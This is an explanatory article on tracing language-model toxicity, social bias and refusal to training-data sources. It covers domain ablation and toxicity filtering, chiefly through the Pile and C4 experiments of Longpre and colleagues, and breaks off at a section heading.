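# Tracing toxicity, social bias and refusal in language models to their training data by removing sources

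## What does it mean to trace a behaviour to a data source by removing it?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal weights so that it predicts each word or word fragment (a token) in a very large body of text, the corpus, from the tokens before it. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then through preference training, which pushes the model towards the better of two answers. Toxic language, stereotypes and refusals of some requests could come from either stage. To find out which text causes such a behaviour, researchers can remove some of the text, train a new model on the rest and compare it with the original.

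A pretraining corpus is usually a mixture of named parts, called domains or sources. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combines 22 sources into 825 GiB of mostly English text, including web pages, biomedical papers, three collections of books, computer code, court opinions, film subtitles and Wikipedia. It also sets how often each source is repeated in training. A full pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and the main web crawl once, so Wikipedia makes up less than 0.8% of the text on disk but 1.53% of the training text. Below, a source's "share" means its percentage of the training text, counting repeats.

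The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, nominally has one source, a public archive of the web called Common Crawl, but its text comes from many different websites. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built it from the April 2019 snapshot. They kept lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences or with any word from a list of obscene terms, leaving about 750 GB. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that Google's patent archive contributed more text to C4 than any other website, with Wikipedia and several newspapers also near the top. Attitudes also differed between sites. Across C4, words near "Jewish" were positive more often than words near "Arab", by 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times*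 articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles.

Experimenters partly decide where one domain stops and the next begins. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the main removal experiments on toxicity. Before running them, the researchers merged the Pile's 22 sources into nine domains, a partition they call subjective. Their "Books" domain combines three of the original sources, and their "Social" domain combines six, from chat logs to the proceedings of the European Parliament.

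### The effect of a domain

Let B be some measured behaviour, such as the percentage of prompts that a model answers with toxic text. The effect of domain *j* on B is then

effect of *j* = B(model trained on everything) − B(model trained without *j*),

with each term averaged over several training runs. If the full model responds toxically to 40% of prompts and the model without books to 36%, books have an effect of +4 points. A negative effect means that the domain had been holding the behaviour down. Longpre and colleagues report the change the other way round, as a relative change from the full model, so a minus sign in their toxicity results means that the removed source had pushed toxicity up.

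The average is needed because two runs on identical text produce somewhat different models. Changing only the pretraining seed, which sets a run's random initial weights and the order of its data, can change a score. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation between runs of up to 2 points of accuracy for some corpora.

### What fills the gap

Removing a source also increases the share of every source that remains. If domain *i* makes up a share *w*<sub>i</sub> of the full corpus, removing domain *j* raises that share to *w*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *w*<sub>j</sub>), because only 1 − *w*<sub>j</sub> of the corpus is left and the shares must still add up to one.

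In the Pile, for example, three book collections make up 12.07%, 2.17% and 0.75% of the corpus, or 14.99% together. Removing them multiplies every other share by about 1.18, so the main web crawl goes from 18.11% to 21.30% and Wikipedia from 1.53% to 1.80%. The new model is trained on no books from those collections and on proportionally more web pages, patents and code, so any difference in its behaviour reflects both changes.

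A crude model shows what the subtraction measures. Suppose a behaviour were the average of what each source would produce alone, weighted by the source's share of the data. Write *w*<sub>j</sub> for the share of source *j*, *b*<sub>j</sub> for the level it would produce, and *r* for the average level of the rest. The full model scores *w*<sub>j</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *w*<sub>j</sub>)*r*, the ablated model scores *r*, and the difference is *w*<sub>j</sub>(*b*<sub>j</sub> − *r*). Real networks do not average their sources like this, but two features of the formula probably carry over. The effect grows with the size of the source, so removing a small, very toxic forum can change toxicity less than removing a huge, mildly toxic web crawl. The effect also depends on the other sources, so the same books could raise toxicity in a corpus of patents and lower it in a corpus of angry forum posts.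 This is also why removing a clean source can make a model more toxic, as happened when Longpre and colleagues left out Wikipedia.

In practice, sources differ a lot in size. Longpre and colleagues first removed duplicate documents from the Pile, and the shares they list differ from the Pile's published weights. Books make up 6.9% of their corpus, the Common Crawl domain 26.9% and the social domain 1.2%. They kept these differences in size on purpose because web pages are more abundant than encyclopedia articles. Their results therefore show the effect of leaving out a whole source, but do not rank the sources by harm per page.

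### Three designs

The total amount of training text is the text from source *j* plus all the other text. An experimenter who changes the amount of text from source *j* must also change the total, the amount of other text, or both, and designs differ in which they change.

The simplest design removes the source without replacing it. If training is shortened to match, the model still reads the same amount of everything else but trains less overall, and a worse score may reflect only the shorter training. If training keeps its length, the model reads proportionally more of each remaining source, as in the example above. Longpre and colleagues list a single training length for all their 1.5-billion-parameter models, 88,064 steps or roughly 185 billion tokens, which implies that models trained on a smaller corpus read the same amount of text from fewer documents. Magnusson and colleagues also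 held the token budget fixed when they trained on Dolma, a large open corpus, with its Reddit text or its code removed.

A second design replaces the source with a text the experimenter chooses. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of one partly trained model on a final 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or text about safety, then gave them identical post-training. This keeps the amount of text equal, and the experimenter knows what replaced the source. But the result only compares the two texts, so a difference between the branches could mean that the safety text helped or that the web text hurt.

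The third design adds a source to a fixed base. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean text, from C4, constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the corpus in steps of five points, and they trained two models at each level, with different seeds. Because the amount of clean text never fell, its loss could not explain a bad result. However, the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with the most 4chan data received over a quarter more training than those with none.

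| Design | Text from source *j* | Other text | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, shorter run | none | same amount | falls |
| Remove, same length | none | grows in proportion | same |
| Replace | none | grows by the chosen substitute | same |
| Add to a fixed base | rises | same amount | rises |

All of these ablations cut the corpus by origin, whereas a filter cuts it by content. A toxicity filter scores every document and drops those above a threshold, so it removes some novels and keeps others. Longpre and colleagues scored documents with Perspective API, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and tried five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3. They also built an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. C4 was built with a cruder filter, a list of obscene words. By Dodge and colleagues' count, it cut the corpus from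 198 billion to 156 billion tokens, and it removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about gay and transgender people. A filter comes closer to isolating the effect of toxic text than removing a domain does, because a domain also contains text that isn't toxic, but what counts as toxic depends on the scorer.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Each of Li and colleagues' models, small by current standards, took up to 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and a corpus with nine domains needs ten models before anyone repeats a run. Influence functions avoid retraining by using a finished model's gradients (the directions in which each training example pushed the weights) to estimate how a particular output would change if a single example had counted slightly more or less. These estimates can rank individual documents, which domain ablation cannot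 do. But they extrapolate from a tiny change, and removing 15% of a corpus is a large one. Single-example estimates also handle redundancy badly. If a slur appears in ten thousand threads on a forum, deleting any one thread does almost nothing, while deleting the forum may do a lot. Retraining without the forum measures that combined effect directly, but it can't separate the effects of individual threads.

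### Measuring toxic generation

The standard test is *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages linked on Reddit. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) sampled the sentences evenly from four bands of toxicity and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores every continuation for toxicity. Researchers then calculate the expected maximum toxicity, which is the average over prompts of the highest score among the 25 continuations, and the proportion of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

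The second number can be high even when few continuations are toxic. GPT-2, a 2019 model, reached 48% on prompts that were not themselves toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance per continuation would produce that figure over 25 continuations. Longpre and colleagues use this measure, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and add a set of prompts that mention gender, race or religion, with 50 continuations each. They test the base model without fine-tuning.

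The toxicity measurements here all depend on Perspective. Gehman and colleagues checked its scores against their own judgement on small samples and found a correlation of 0.83 for human-written documents but only 0.65 for text from GPT-2, and these experiments score model-generated text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes more serious problems. Jigsaw retrained the scorer without version numbers, and when other researchers later rescored the prompts, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Toxicity scores from different years are therefore not comparable. Using Perspective both to filter the corpus and to grade the model is also circular, because whatever it overlooks stays in the training text and goes unnoticed in the output. Scores gathered over a short period within one study are more reliable, and the circularity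 largely disappears when experiments remove whole sources instead of filtering. Repeating the old measurements will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

### Measuring toxicity identification

Here the model has to judge text that somebody else wrote. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each of their pretrained models on labelled examples and then tested it on new ones, using three datasets that define toxicity differently. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) built Social Bias Frames from 44,671 posts on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and asked three people per post whether it could offend anyone. DynaHate covers hateful speech such as dehumanisation and derogation, in examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. ToxiGen concentrates on subtle and implicit attacks on minority groups, often without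 rude words. The labels are open to dispute, since pairs of annotators in Social Bias Frames agreed on offensiveness only 76% of the time.

The score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Since all models get the same fine-tuning, any difference that remains between them should come from pretraining. That difference will tend to be small, because 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on labelled insults can teach a model much of what it did not learn in pretraining.

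Generating toxic text and identifying it are separate abilities, even though both depend on having read some. Generation is measured by how much probability a model gives to a toxic continuation in a certain context, and identification by how well it can tell toxic text from harmless text. A content moderator, for example, can recognise hundreds of slurs without using them. A model that produced only random letters would generate no toxic text but would be useless as a moderator. Developers want a model that rarely generates toxic text and is good at identifying it, but removing one source can reduce both generation and identification, as Longpre and colleagues saw when they removed books or web pages.

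### Measuring social bias and refusal

Tests of social bias measure whether a model prefers one group over another when the facts support no preference. Dodge and colleagues gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities. Each question described two people of different ethnicities in an everyday scene and asked which of them fit a negative description, such as being a bad driver, or a positive one. The negative and positive questions were paired, so a model that always named the same group would get a neutral score, and one that named it only for the bad things would look biased. The model favoured "Jewish" over "Arab", which matches the sentiment gap in C4, but without a retrained model this is only a correlation. Other stereotype tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Pronoun tests use sentences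 with two people and one pronoun, and compare a model's accuracy when the right answer fits an occupational stereotype (the nurse is "she") and when it goes against one.

Measuring refusal requires a post-trained assistant, since a base model has not been trained to decline requests. An experiment on pretraining sources therefore has to give every base model the same post-training, and chance affects both stages of training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, vary the random seed of each stage separately. They draw 20 answers from a model to every prompt, and a second model trained for the purpose labels each answer as a refusal or not, which gives a refusal rate for each prompt instead of a single yes or no. Their prompts include 1,240 plain harmful requests, 3,212 jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safety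 training) and 1,774 benign requests, without which a model that refused everything would look ideal.

A simpler method searches the answers for stock phrases. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses a short list of patterns such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "against my guidelines". Phrase matching is easy to reproduce, but it can miss a refusal in unusual words and can count an apology just before a full answer as a refusal. This is a particular problem in source-removal experiments, because a model with different pretraining may phrase its refusals differently, and the detector would then count a change in wording as a change in behaviour.

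## Which sources make a model generate or recognise toxic text?

Longpre and colleagues trained ten 1.5-billion-weight models, one on the whole Pile and nine on versions that each lacked one domain. Removing books or either of the two web domains made models worse at identifying toxic text. Removing books or web pages linked from Reddit also made models generate slightly less toxic text, while removing Wikipedia made them generate more. The other removals had little effect. The researchers trained only one model on each corpus, and most of the differences are small enough that variation between training runs could account for them.

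The "Common Crawl" domain is a filtered general crawl of the web, while "OpenWeb" contains only pages that Reddit users linked to in upvoted posts. "Code" includes maths problems and programming questions, and "Legal" includes patents.

In the table below, the identification and generation scores are average percentage changes from the full model, so a negative score means worse identification or less toxic generation. The next two columns give the percentages of toxic and of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The last column gives the average percentage of toxic continuations for prompts that mention gender, race or religion, with a 95% confidence interval.

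| Domain removed | Share of data | Identification score | Generation score | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 ± 0.7 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.1 | +0.4 | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 ± 0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4 | +4.2 | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 ± 0.6 |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3 | −6.2 | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 ± 0.8 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.5 | −5.2 | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 ± 0.6 |
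| Legal | 9.0% | −0.4 | +0.8 | 88.2 | 46.1 | 4.7 ± 0.8 |
| Academic | 12.9% | 0.0 | −1.2 | 86.5 | 46.4 | 4.5 ± 0.7 |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 | 87.6 | 46.3 | 4.6 ± 0.7 |
| Code | 19.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 | 87.6 | 46.5 | 4.7 ± 0.7 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −1.9 | −2.1 | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 ± 0.6 |

All the models apparently trained on about 185 billion tokens, so a shorter training run probably does not explain any of these differences. The full model made about 1.2 passes through its corpus of 157 billion tokens. Removing books left 146 billion tokens, for almost 1.3 passes, and removing Common Crawl left 114 billion, for about 1.6. The model without Common Crawl therefore trained on less varied text.

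### Identification

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately for each of the three identification datasets and scored it on four test sets, two of them from separate rounds of DynaHate. The average AUC was 88.6% for the full model, 87.5% without books, 87.3% without OpenWeb and 86.9% without Common Crawl. Most of the drop came from DynaHate, where removing Common Crawl lowered AUC by 3.4 points in one round. On Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen, no removal lowered it by more than 0.8 points.

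These changes are small but consistent. On each of the four test sets, the three models each trained without one of books, OpenWeb or Common Crawl scored below all seven others. Luck in fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce that pattern. An unlucky pretraining run could lower all four of a model's scores, but this would have had to happen to exactly these three models. The exact sizes of the changes are less reliable, because the same paper gives two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and they differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames, more than twice the loss from removing any domain.

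It is less clear that the models got worse at identifying toxic text because they had read fewer insults. Longpre and colleagues also tested all ten models on 27 question-answering datasets unrelated to toxicity. The average score fell by 4.9% without Common Crawl, 2.8% without books and 1.4% without OpenWeb. Across the nine removals, the correlation between the change in question answering and the change in toxicity identification is about 0.87, calculated from the published scores. Part of the loss in identification may therefore be a general loss of skill with language, but probably not all of it. Removing PubMed, a collection of biomedical articles, lowered question answering by 1.4%, the same as removing OpenWeb, but lowered identification by only 0.2%, compared with 1.5% for OpenWeb.

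### What the generation score contains

The overall generation score is harder to interpret because it combines three tests with very different scales. Longpre and colleagues describe their scores as mean performance relative to a baseline. Averaging the percentage changes on the three tests reproduces all nine published scores to within half a point, and rounding can explain the difference. The table below shows this recalculation for five domains.

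| Domain removed | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Recalculated mean | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | −1.7% | −4.2% | −13.0% | −6.3% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb | −1.0% | −7.3% | −6.5% | −4.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | −1.2% | +1.8% | −6.5% | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Wikipedia | +0.1% | +8.8% | +4.3% | +4.4% | +4.2% |
| Social | −3.9% | +4.0% | +2.2% | +0.7% | +0.4% |

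The identity prompts have an outsized influence because only 4.6% of the full model's continuations of them were toxic, so a change of a few tenths of a point is a large percentage change. When Common Crawl was removed, almost all of the overall fall in toxicity came from a drop from 4.6% to 4.3% on these prompts, which is well inside the margin of error. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity rose from 45.4% to 46.2%. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that removing Common Crawl makes a model less toxic, even though Longpre and colleagues list it with books and OpenWeb as the removals that most reduced both generation and identification.

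The result for books is stronger, but it also depends on the identity prompts, which account for about two thirds of the overall fall. The confidence intervals on those prompts overlap too, at 3.2% to 4.8% without books and 3.9% to 5.3% for the full model. Without the identity prompts, the average change is −2.9% from removing books and −4.1% from removing OpenWeb, so removing books no longer reduces toxicity the most.

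Wikipedia shows the opposite pattern. About two thirds of its effect comes from non-toxic prompts, where the rate rose from 45.4% to 49.4%. Nearly all the rest comes from the identity prompts, where the rise from 4.6% to 4.8% is well within the margin of error. The rate on toxic prompts barely changed.

The results on toxic prompts are weak evidence about any domain. Nearly nine in ten of these prompts already lead to at least one toxic continuation, which leaves little room for a rise, and the largest fall came from removing Social, the smallest domain. On non-toxic prompts, removing Social raised toxicity. These two changes almost cancel out in the overall score of +0.4%.

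The baseline is also uncertain. The full model's rate on non-toxic prompts is 45.4% in the domain table but 44.4% in Longpre and colleagues' table of filtering results, although all its other scores are identical. If 44.4% is right, the changes become −5.6% for books, −4.2% for OpenWeb, −1.2% for Common Crawl and +5.2% for Wikipedia. All four keep their signs, but Common Crawl's effect looks even weaker.

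Comparing the ablated models with each other avoids this problem. On non-toxic prompts, the five models each missing one of legal text, academic papers, PubMed, code or Common Crawl scored between 46.1% and 46.5%, although they had lost anywhere from 9% to 27% of the corpus. The model without OpenWeb scored about 4 points lower than these five, the one without books about 3 points lower and the one without Wikipedia about 3 points higher. These three differences don't depend on which baseline is right. The five scores could still be similar partly by chance, and only repeated runs would show how much.

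Even the effects that hold up are small. If every non-toxic prompt were equally likely to lead to toxic text, the full model's 45.4% would correspond to a 2.4% chance that any one continuation is toxic. That chance would be about 2.2% without OpenWeb, 2.3% without books and 2.7% without Wikipedia. Removing an entire domain is an imprecise way to make a model less toxic. In the same study, applying a strict toxicity filter to the whole Pile lowered the overall generation score by 31%.

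### Why books matter

The books' average toxicity score from Perspective was 3.5 times that of the Pile as a whole. Social came next at 1.6 times, followed by OpenWeb at 1.2 and Common Crawl at 1.1. Books also scored 4.3 times the average for profanity and 4.1 times for sexual content. Longpre and colleagues point out that well-edited books can contain strong language and erotic subjects.

Books also scored 1.9 times the average for quality, behind only Wikipedia at 3.0. Their score is high partly because the classifier's developers trained it to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. But it still shows that a developer can't expect a filter for low-quality text to catch toxic text as well. In the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores had higher average quality than those with low ones.

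Leaving books out of the training data lowered the model's scores by 6.5% on common-sense questions and by 4.4% on "contrast sets", which are questions that researchers altered slightly to make them harder. Longpre and colleagues recommend collecting more books and varied web text, and dealing with toxic generation by other means.

The toxicity figure for books is hard to interpret. Perspective's developers trained it on comments from online forums, and the Pile's books are more than five times as long as its average document. A long novel has much more room for something offensive than a forum comment, so a high score for the whole book doesn't necessarily mean that a typical page is toxic. The Books domain also mixes modern literature, unpublished books and classics from before 1919. Longpre and colleagues removed them all together, so we can't tell from the experiment which collection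 raised toxicity.

### Size and toxicity

Common Crawl is almost four times as large as Books, but removing it affected the overall generation score only about a third as much as removing Books. For each percentage point of the corpus removed, the score fell by 0.9% for Books and 0.08% for Common Crawl. Size mattered more for identification. Removing Common Crawl had the largest effect of any domain on that score, but only about one and a half times the effect of removing Books.

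The simple averaging model from the previous section explains part of this. Using each domain's average Perspective score as its toxicity, the model predicts that removing books would lower toxicity by about 16% and removing Common Crawl would raise it by about 1%. Removing Common Crawl has little effect despite its size because its text is about as toxic as the rest of the corpus.

The same calculation fails badly for some of the cleaner domains. PubMed makes up 14.9% of the data and its average toxicity is only 0.7 times that of the Pile, so removing it should raise toxicity by between 6% and 7%. The measured change was −0.2%. Wikipedia's toxicity is 0.6 times the average, so removing it should raise toxicity by about 1%, but the measured rise was 4.2%. The averaging model cannot produce a rise that large, because removing 2.1% of the corpus could raise average toxicity by only 2.1% even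 if Wikipedia contained no toxic text.

One explanation is that models don't draw equally on all their training data. The test prompts are the openings of sentences from web pages, and to continue them, a model probably relies more on news, encyclopedia articles and stories than on biomedical papers. PubMed could then be large and clean without affecting the result, while Wikipedia could have more influence than its size suggests. Another explanation is that the Wikipedia result is partly chance. One run isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

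A different kind of evidence makes at least the direction of the Wikipedia effect plausible. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that gives a model the web address of each document during pretraining. The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify, which is a separate classifier from Perspective but was also trained on data from Jigsaw. Starting the text with Wikipedia's address made it less toxic, even for an ordinary model trained without addresses. Models therefore associate Wikipedia with less toxic language. But this only shows what happens when a prompt calls for text in the style of Wikipedia. The prompts in the Pile experiment did not mention Wikipedia, and the claim there is that training on Wikipedia makes a model's *other* text less toxic too.

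The effect of removing OpenWeb may have been inflated because the test prompts resemble its data. Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit whose most common sites are almost all news sites. The Pile's OpenWeb domain was collected later in the same way, so the full model may have trained on some of the pages that supplied the prompts, including the original endings of the sentences. The model without OpenWeb had less chance to learn those endings, or how such pages usually continue, which could help to explain why the removal had its largest effect on non-toxic prompts. Prompts from another source would be a fairer test. The identity prompts come from templates and so avoid this problem, but the fall there, from 4.6% to 4.3%, is too small to confirm the result.

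The Pile experiment has no control in which the same amount of text is removed at random, so it does not directly test whether losing any 7% of the corpus would have the same effect as losing the books. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of social bias in small models, includes such a control. One run removed every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the corpus, and another removed an equal number of non-toxic sentences. Both removals hurt general performance by a similar amount, but only removing the toxic sentences produced the full drop in bias. In the Pile experiment, the large and mostly non-toxic domains serve as a rough substitute for a control. Removing code or PubMed took away two to three times as much text as removing books did, but changed the generation score by less than 1%. A smaller corpus alone therefore does not seem to make a model less toxic.

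### Reddit and the comparison with OPT

A year before Longpre and colleagues' experiments, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) at Meta attributed toxicity to a source by comparing finished models. *OPT* describes OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that they built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Its corpus of about 180 billion tokens combined parts of the Pile with news, stories, books and Reddit discussions, and they kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit thread.

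OPT-175B was better at detecting racist and sexist statements than Davinci, the version of GPT-3 available through OpenAI's interface. Their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, combine the share of hateful statements a model catches with the share of flagged statements that are hateful. Without examples in the prompt, OPT-175B scored 0.667 and Davinci 0.628. With a few examples and a yes-or-no question, they scored 0.759 and 0.354. OPT-175B was also more likely than Davinci or Google's PaLM to generate toxic text when tested on 10,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated social media in its training data had exposed OPT-175B to more toxic language, making it more likely both to detect and to generate such language.

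Longpre and colleagues later found the same pairing of abilities when they removed books, but the comparison between OPT-175B and Davinci can't isolate Reddit's effect. The two models had different developers and training corpora, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's interface might include safety controls that affected Davinci's answers. Davinci's score also fell from 0.628 to 0.354 when the prompt included examples, which looks more like a problem with the prompt format than a lack of familiarity with hate speech. OPT-175B was also trained on books and OpenWeb, two of the domains that affected toxicity in the Pile experiment. A direct test would require a second OPT-175B trained without Reddit, which Zhang and colleagues did not train.

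The Pile's Social domain is a poor substitute for that missing test because it contains no Reddit posts. It consists of technical support chats, emails from the energy company Enron, comments from the technology site Hacker News, film and video subtitles and speeches from the European Parliament. Removing it changed the identification score by +0.1% and the generation score by +0.4%. Although its average toxicity is 1.6 times that of the Pile, the domain is so small that the averaging model predicts removing it would lower toxicity by only about 0.5%, far too little for a single run to detect. Reddit posts were a primary source of data for OPT-175B and could have had a substantial effect there. However, the books result shows that conversation on the internet is not the only plausible cause of toxic output.

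Later experiments have not filled this gap. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on the Dolma corpus without its Reddit text, but they compared the models' accuracy on general benchmarks, not their toxicity. Li and colleagues did measure toxicity in their experiment with 4chan, which also avoids one weakness of the Pile experiment because adding 4chan data left general ability almost unchanged. In models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 31.2% with no 4chan data and 32.8% when it made up 20% of the corpus. Guessing would give 25%, so these small models had little knowledge to lose.

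Such experiments are rare partly because they are expensive. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) proposes a cheaper method. The researchers train a separate model on each part of a corpus, all from the same partly trained starting point, then average the weights of several models to estimate how one trained on all of those parts would perform. They can simulate removing a source by leaving its model out of the average, without retraining. So far they have tested the method on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts new text. The results may not carry over to toxicity, which is usually measured by the worst of 25 continuations rather than by average predictions. The shared starting point was also trained for 42 billion tokens on Project Gutenberg books and English Wikipedia, so every model had already learned from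 two of the sources that seem to matter most for toxicity. Researchers would need a starting point trained on neither to study books or Wikipedia this way.

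## What happens when toxic documents are filtered out of every source?

Longpre and colleagues also applied toxicity filters to all of C4 and all of the Pile, which had much larger effects than their domain ablations. Their strictest filter halved the toxic generation score on C4, but it also made the model worse at identifying toxic text and slightly worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity.

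### How the filters work

The simplest filter discards every document that contains a word from a list of banned words. It ignores context, so it drops a page that quotes a slur to condemn it and keeps one that insults people in ordinary words.

A classifier filter drops every document that scores above a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. If three documents score 0.97, 0.6 and 0.1 for toxicity, a threshold of 0.95 removes only the first and a threshold of 0.5 removes the first two. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose.

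An inverse filter uses the same toxicity scores to remove the least toxic documents. Longpre and colleagues dropped every C4 document that scored below 0.06, which was 7.8% of the data. This adds no toxic text, but it raises each remaining document's share of the data by about 8%.

They used a version of C4 built without its usual word-list filter, to test that list as one more filter. All the models apparently trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the smallest corpus trained on each document about 1.6 times as often as the model with the full corpus.

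### Results on C4

As in the table of domain ablations, the scores below are average percentage changes, here measured from the model trained on unfiltered C4. The column for non-toxic prompts gives the percentage of those prompts that led to any toxic continuation.

| Filter | Data kept | Identification score | Generation score | Non-toxic prompts | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
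| Inverse, 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | 49.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 0.0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 41.9 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | 40.3 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | 34.8 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | 30.0 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | 19.8 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | 31.8 | – |

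From 0.95 downwards, each stricter threshold lowered the toxicity rate on all three generation tests. Five separately trained models are unlikely to follow this pattern by chance, so the result is much better supported than any from the domain ablations, which had only one model per source. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the chance that a single continuation is toxic would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.9% under the strictest filter.

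Removing the most toxic 2.3% of the data had no measurable effect on generation, while removing the next 2.8% lowered the score by 9%. The most extreme documents may be so unlike ordinary web pages that the test prompts rarely lead the model to produce similar text, but a single run at each threshold isn't enough to tell.

Identification also fell at every step, but only slightly until the last. Most of the 5.2% drop at the 0.3 threshold came from DynaHate, where AUC fell from 89.0% to 82.1% in one round and from 84.2% to 75.6% in the other. The same threshold removed about the same share of the Pile but lowered identification by only 2.7%, so the C4 figure may partly reflect an unlucky run.

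The model trained with the inverse filter identified toxic text better than models trained with no filter or any other toxicity filter on all four test sets, with an average AUC of 90.1% against 88.9% for unfiltered C4. The baseline is uncertain, but the average improvement is still about 1.5% with the paper's other set of scores for unfiltered C4. With those scores, the gain on Social Bias Frames shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.1, while the gains on DynaHate grow. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters for building models that detect toxic text.

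The drawback is that toxic generation increases by more than the change in the data would suggest. Removing 7.8% of a corpus can raise its average toxicity by at most 8.5%, even if the removed text contained no toxicity. Yet on non-toxic prompts, the estimated risk per continuation rose by about a quarter, from 2.1% to 2.7%. Removing Wikipedia from the Pile also raised toxicity by more than the maximum under the averaging model. Very clean text may reduce toxic generation by more than its share of the corpus would imply, although each of these results comes from one model.

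### What a filter misses

Word lists are less efficient than classifiers. In both C4 and the Pile, the list discarded about one and a half times as much text as the classifier for a similar reduction in toxic generation. On C4, the list removed 21.4% of the data and lowered toxic generation by 25.6%, while a classifier threshold of 0.7 removed 14.2% and lowered it by nearly as much. On the Pile, the list removed 29.3% of the data for a 28.0% reduction, and a threshold of 0.5 removed 19.3% for a 26.7% reduction.

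The word list is still a useful check, because filtering and grading with the same scorer is circular. The word list doesn't use Perspective, yet Perspective scored the resulting model as much less toxic.

Even after the strictest filtering, the model responded toxically to 55% of toxic prompts at least once in 25 attempts. One reason is that the scorers miss much of the toxicity in long documents. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 491 web pages and ran Perspective on each page in 500-character chunks, taking the highest score. Perspective found only 51% of the toxic pages, although 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The comparison is a little unfair to Perspective, because the experts also counted misinformation and instructions for crime or self-harm, which its developers did not train it to find.

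Mendu and colleagues then wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, which found 79% of the toxic pages, and used it to label a million pages from each of three web corpora. It labeled 4.1% of Common Crawl pages toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4, which had been filtered with the word list. Most of the difference is sexual content, which made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4. Hateful or violent pages made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. C4's other cleaning rules also changed its mix of pages, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word list, but a list of obscene words would probably catch pornography more reliably than hatred.

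The labels separate toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a news report on a riot or an article on preventing suicide. Topical pages made up 6.8% of C4, over three times the share of toxic ones. Mendu and colleagues argue that filters should keep topical pages because models need such text to understand sensitive subjects. They built a smaller classifier that makes this distinction but did not train a language model on the filtered text, so it is unknown whether keeping topical pages would preserve a model's ability to identify toxic text.

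### Is the loss just a loss of data?

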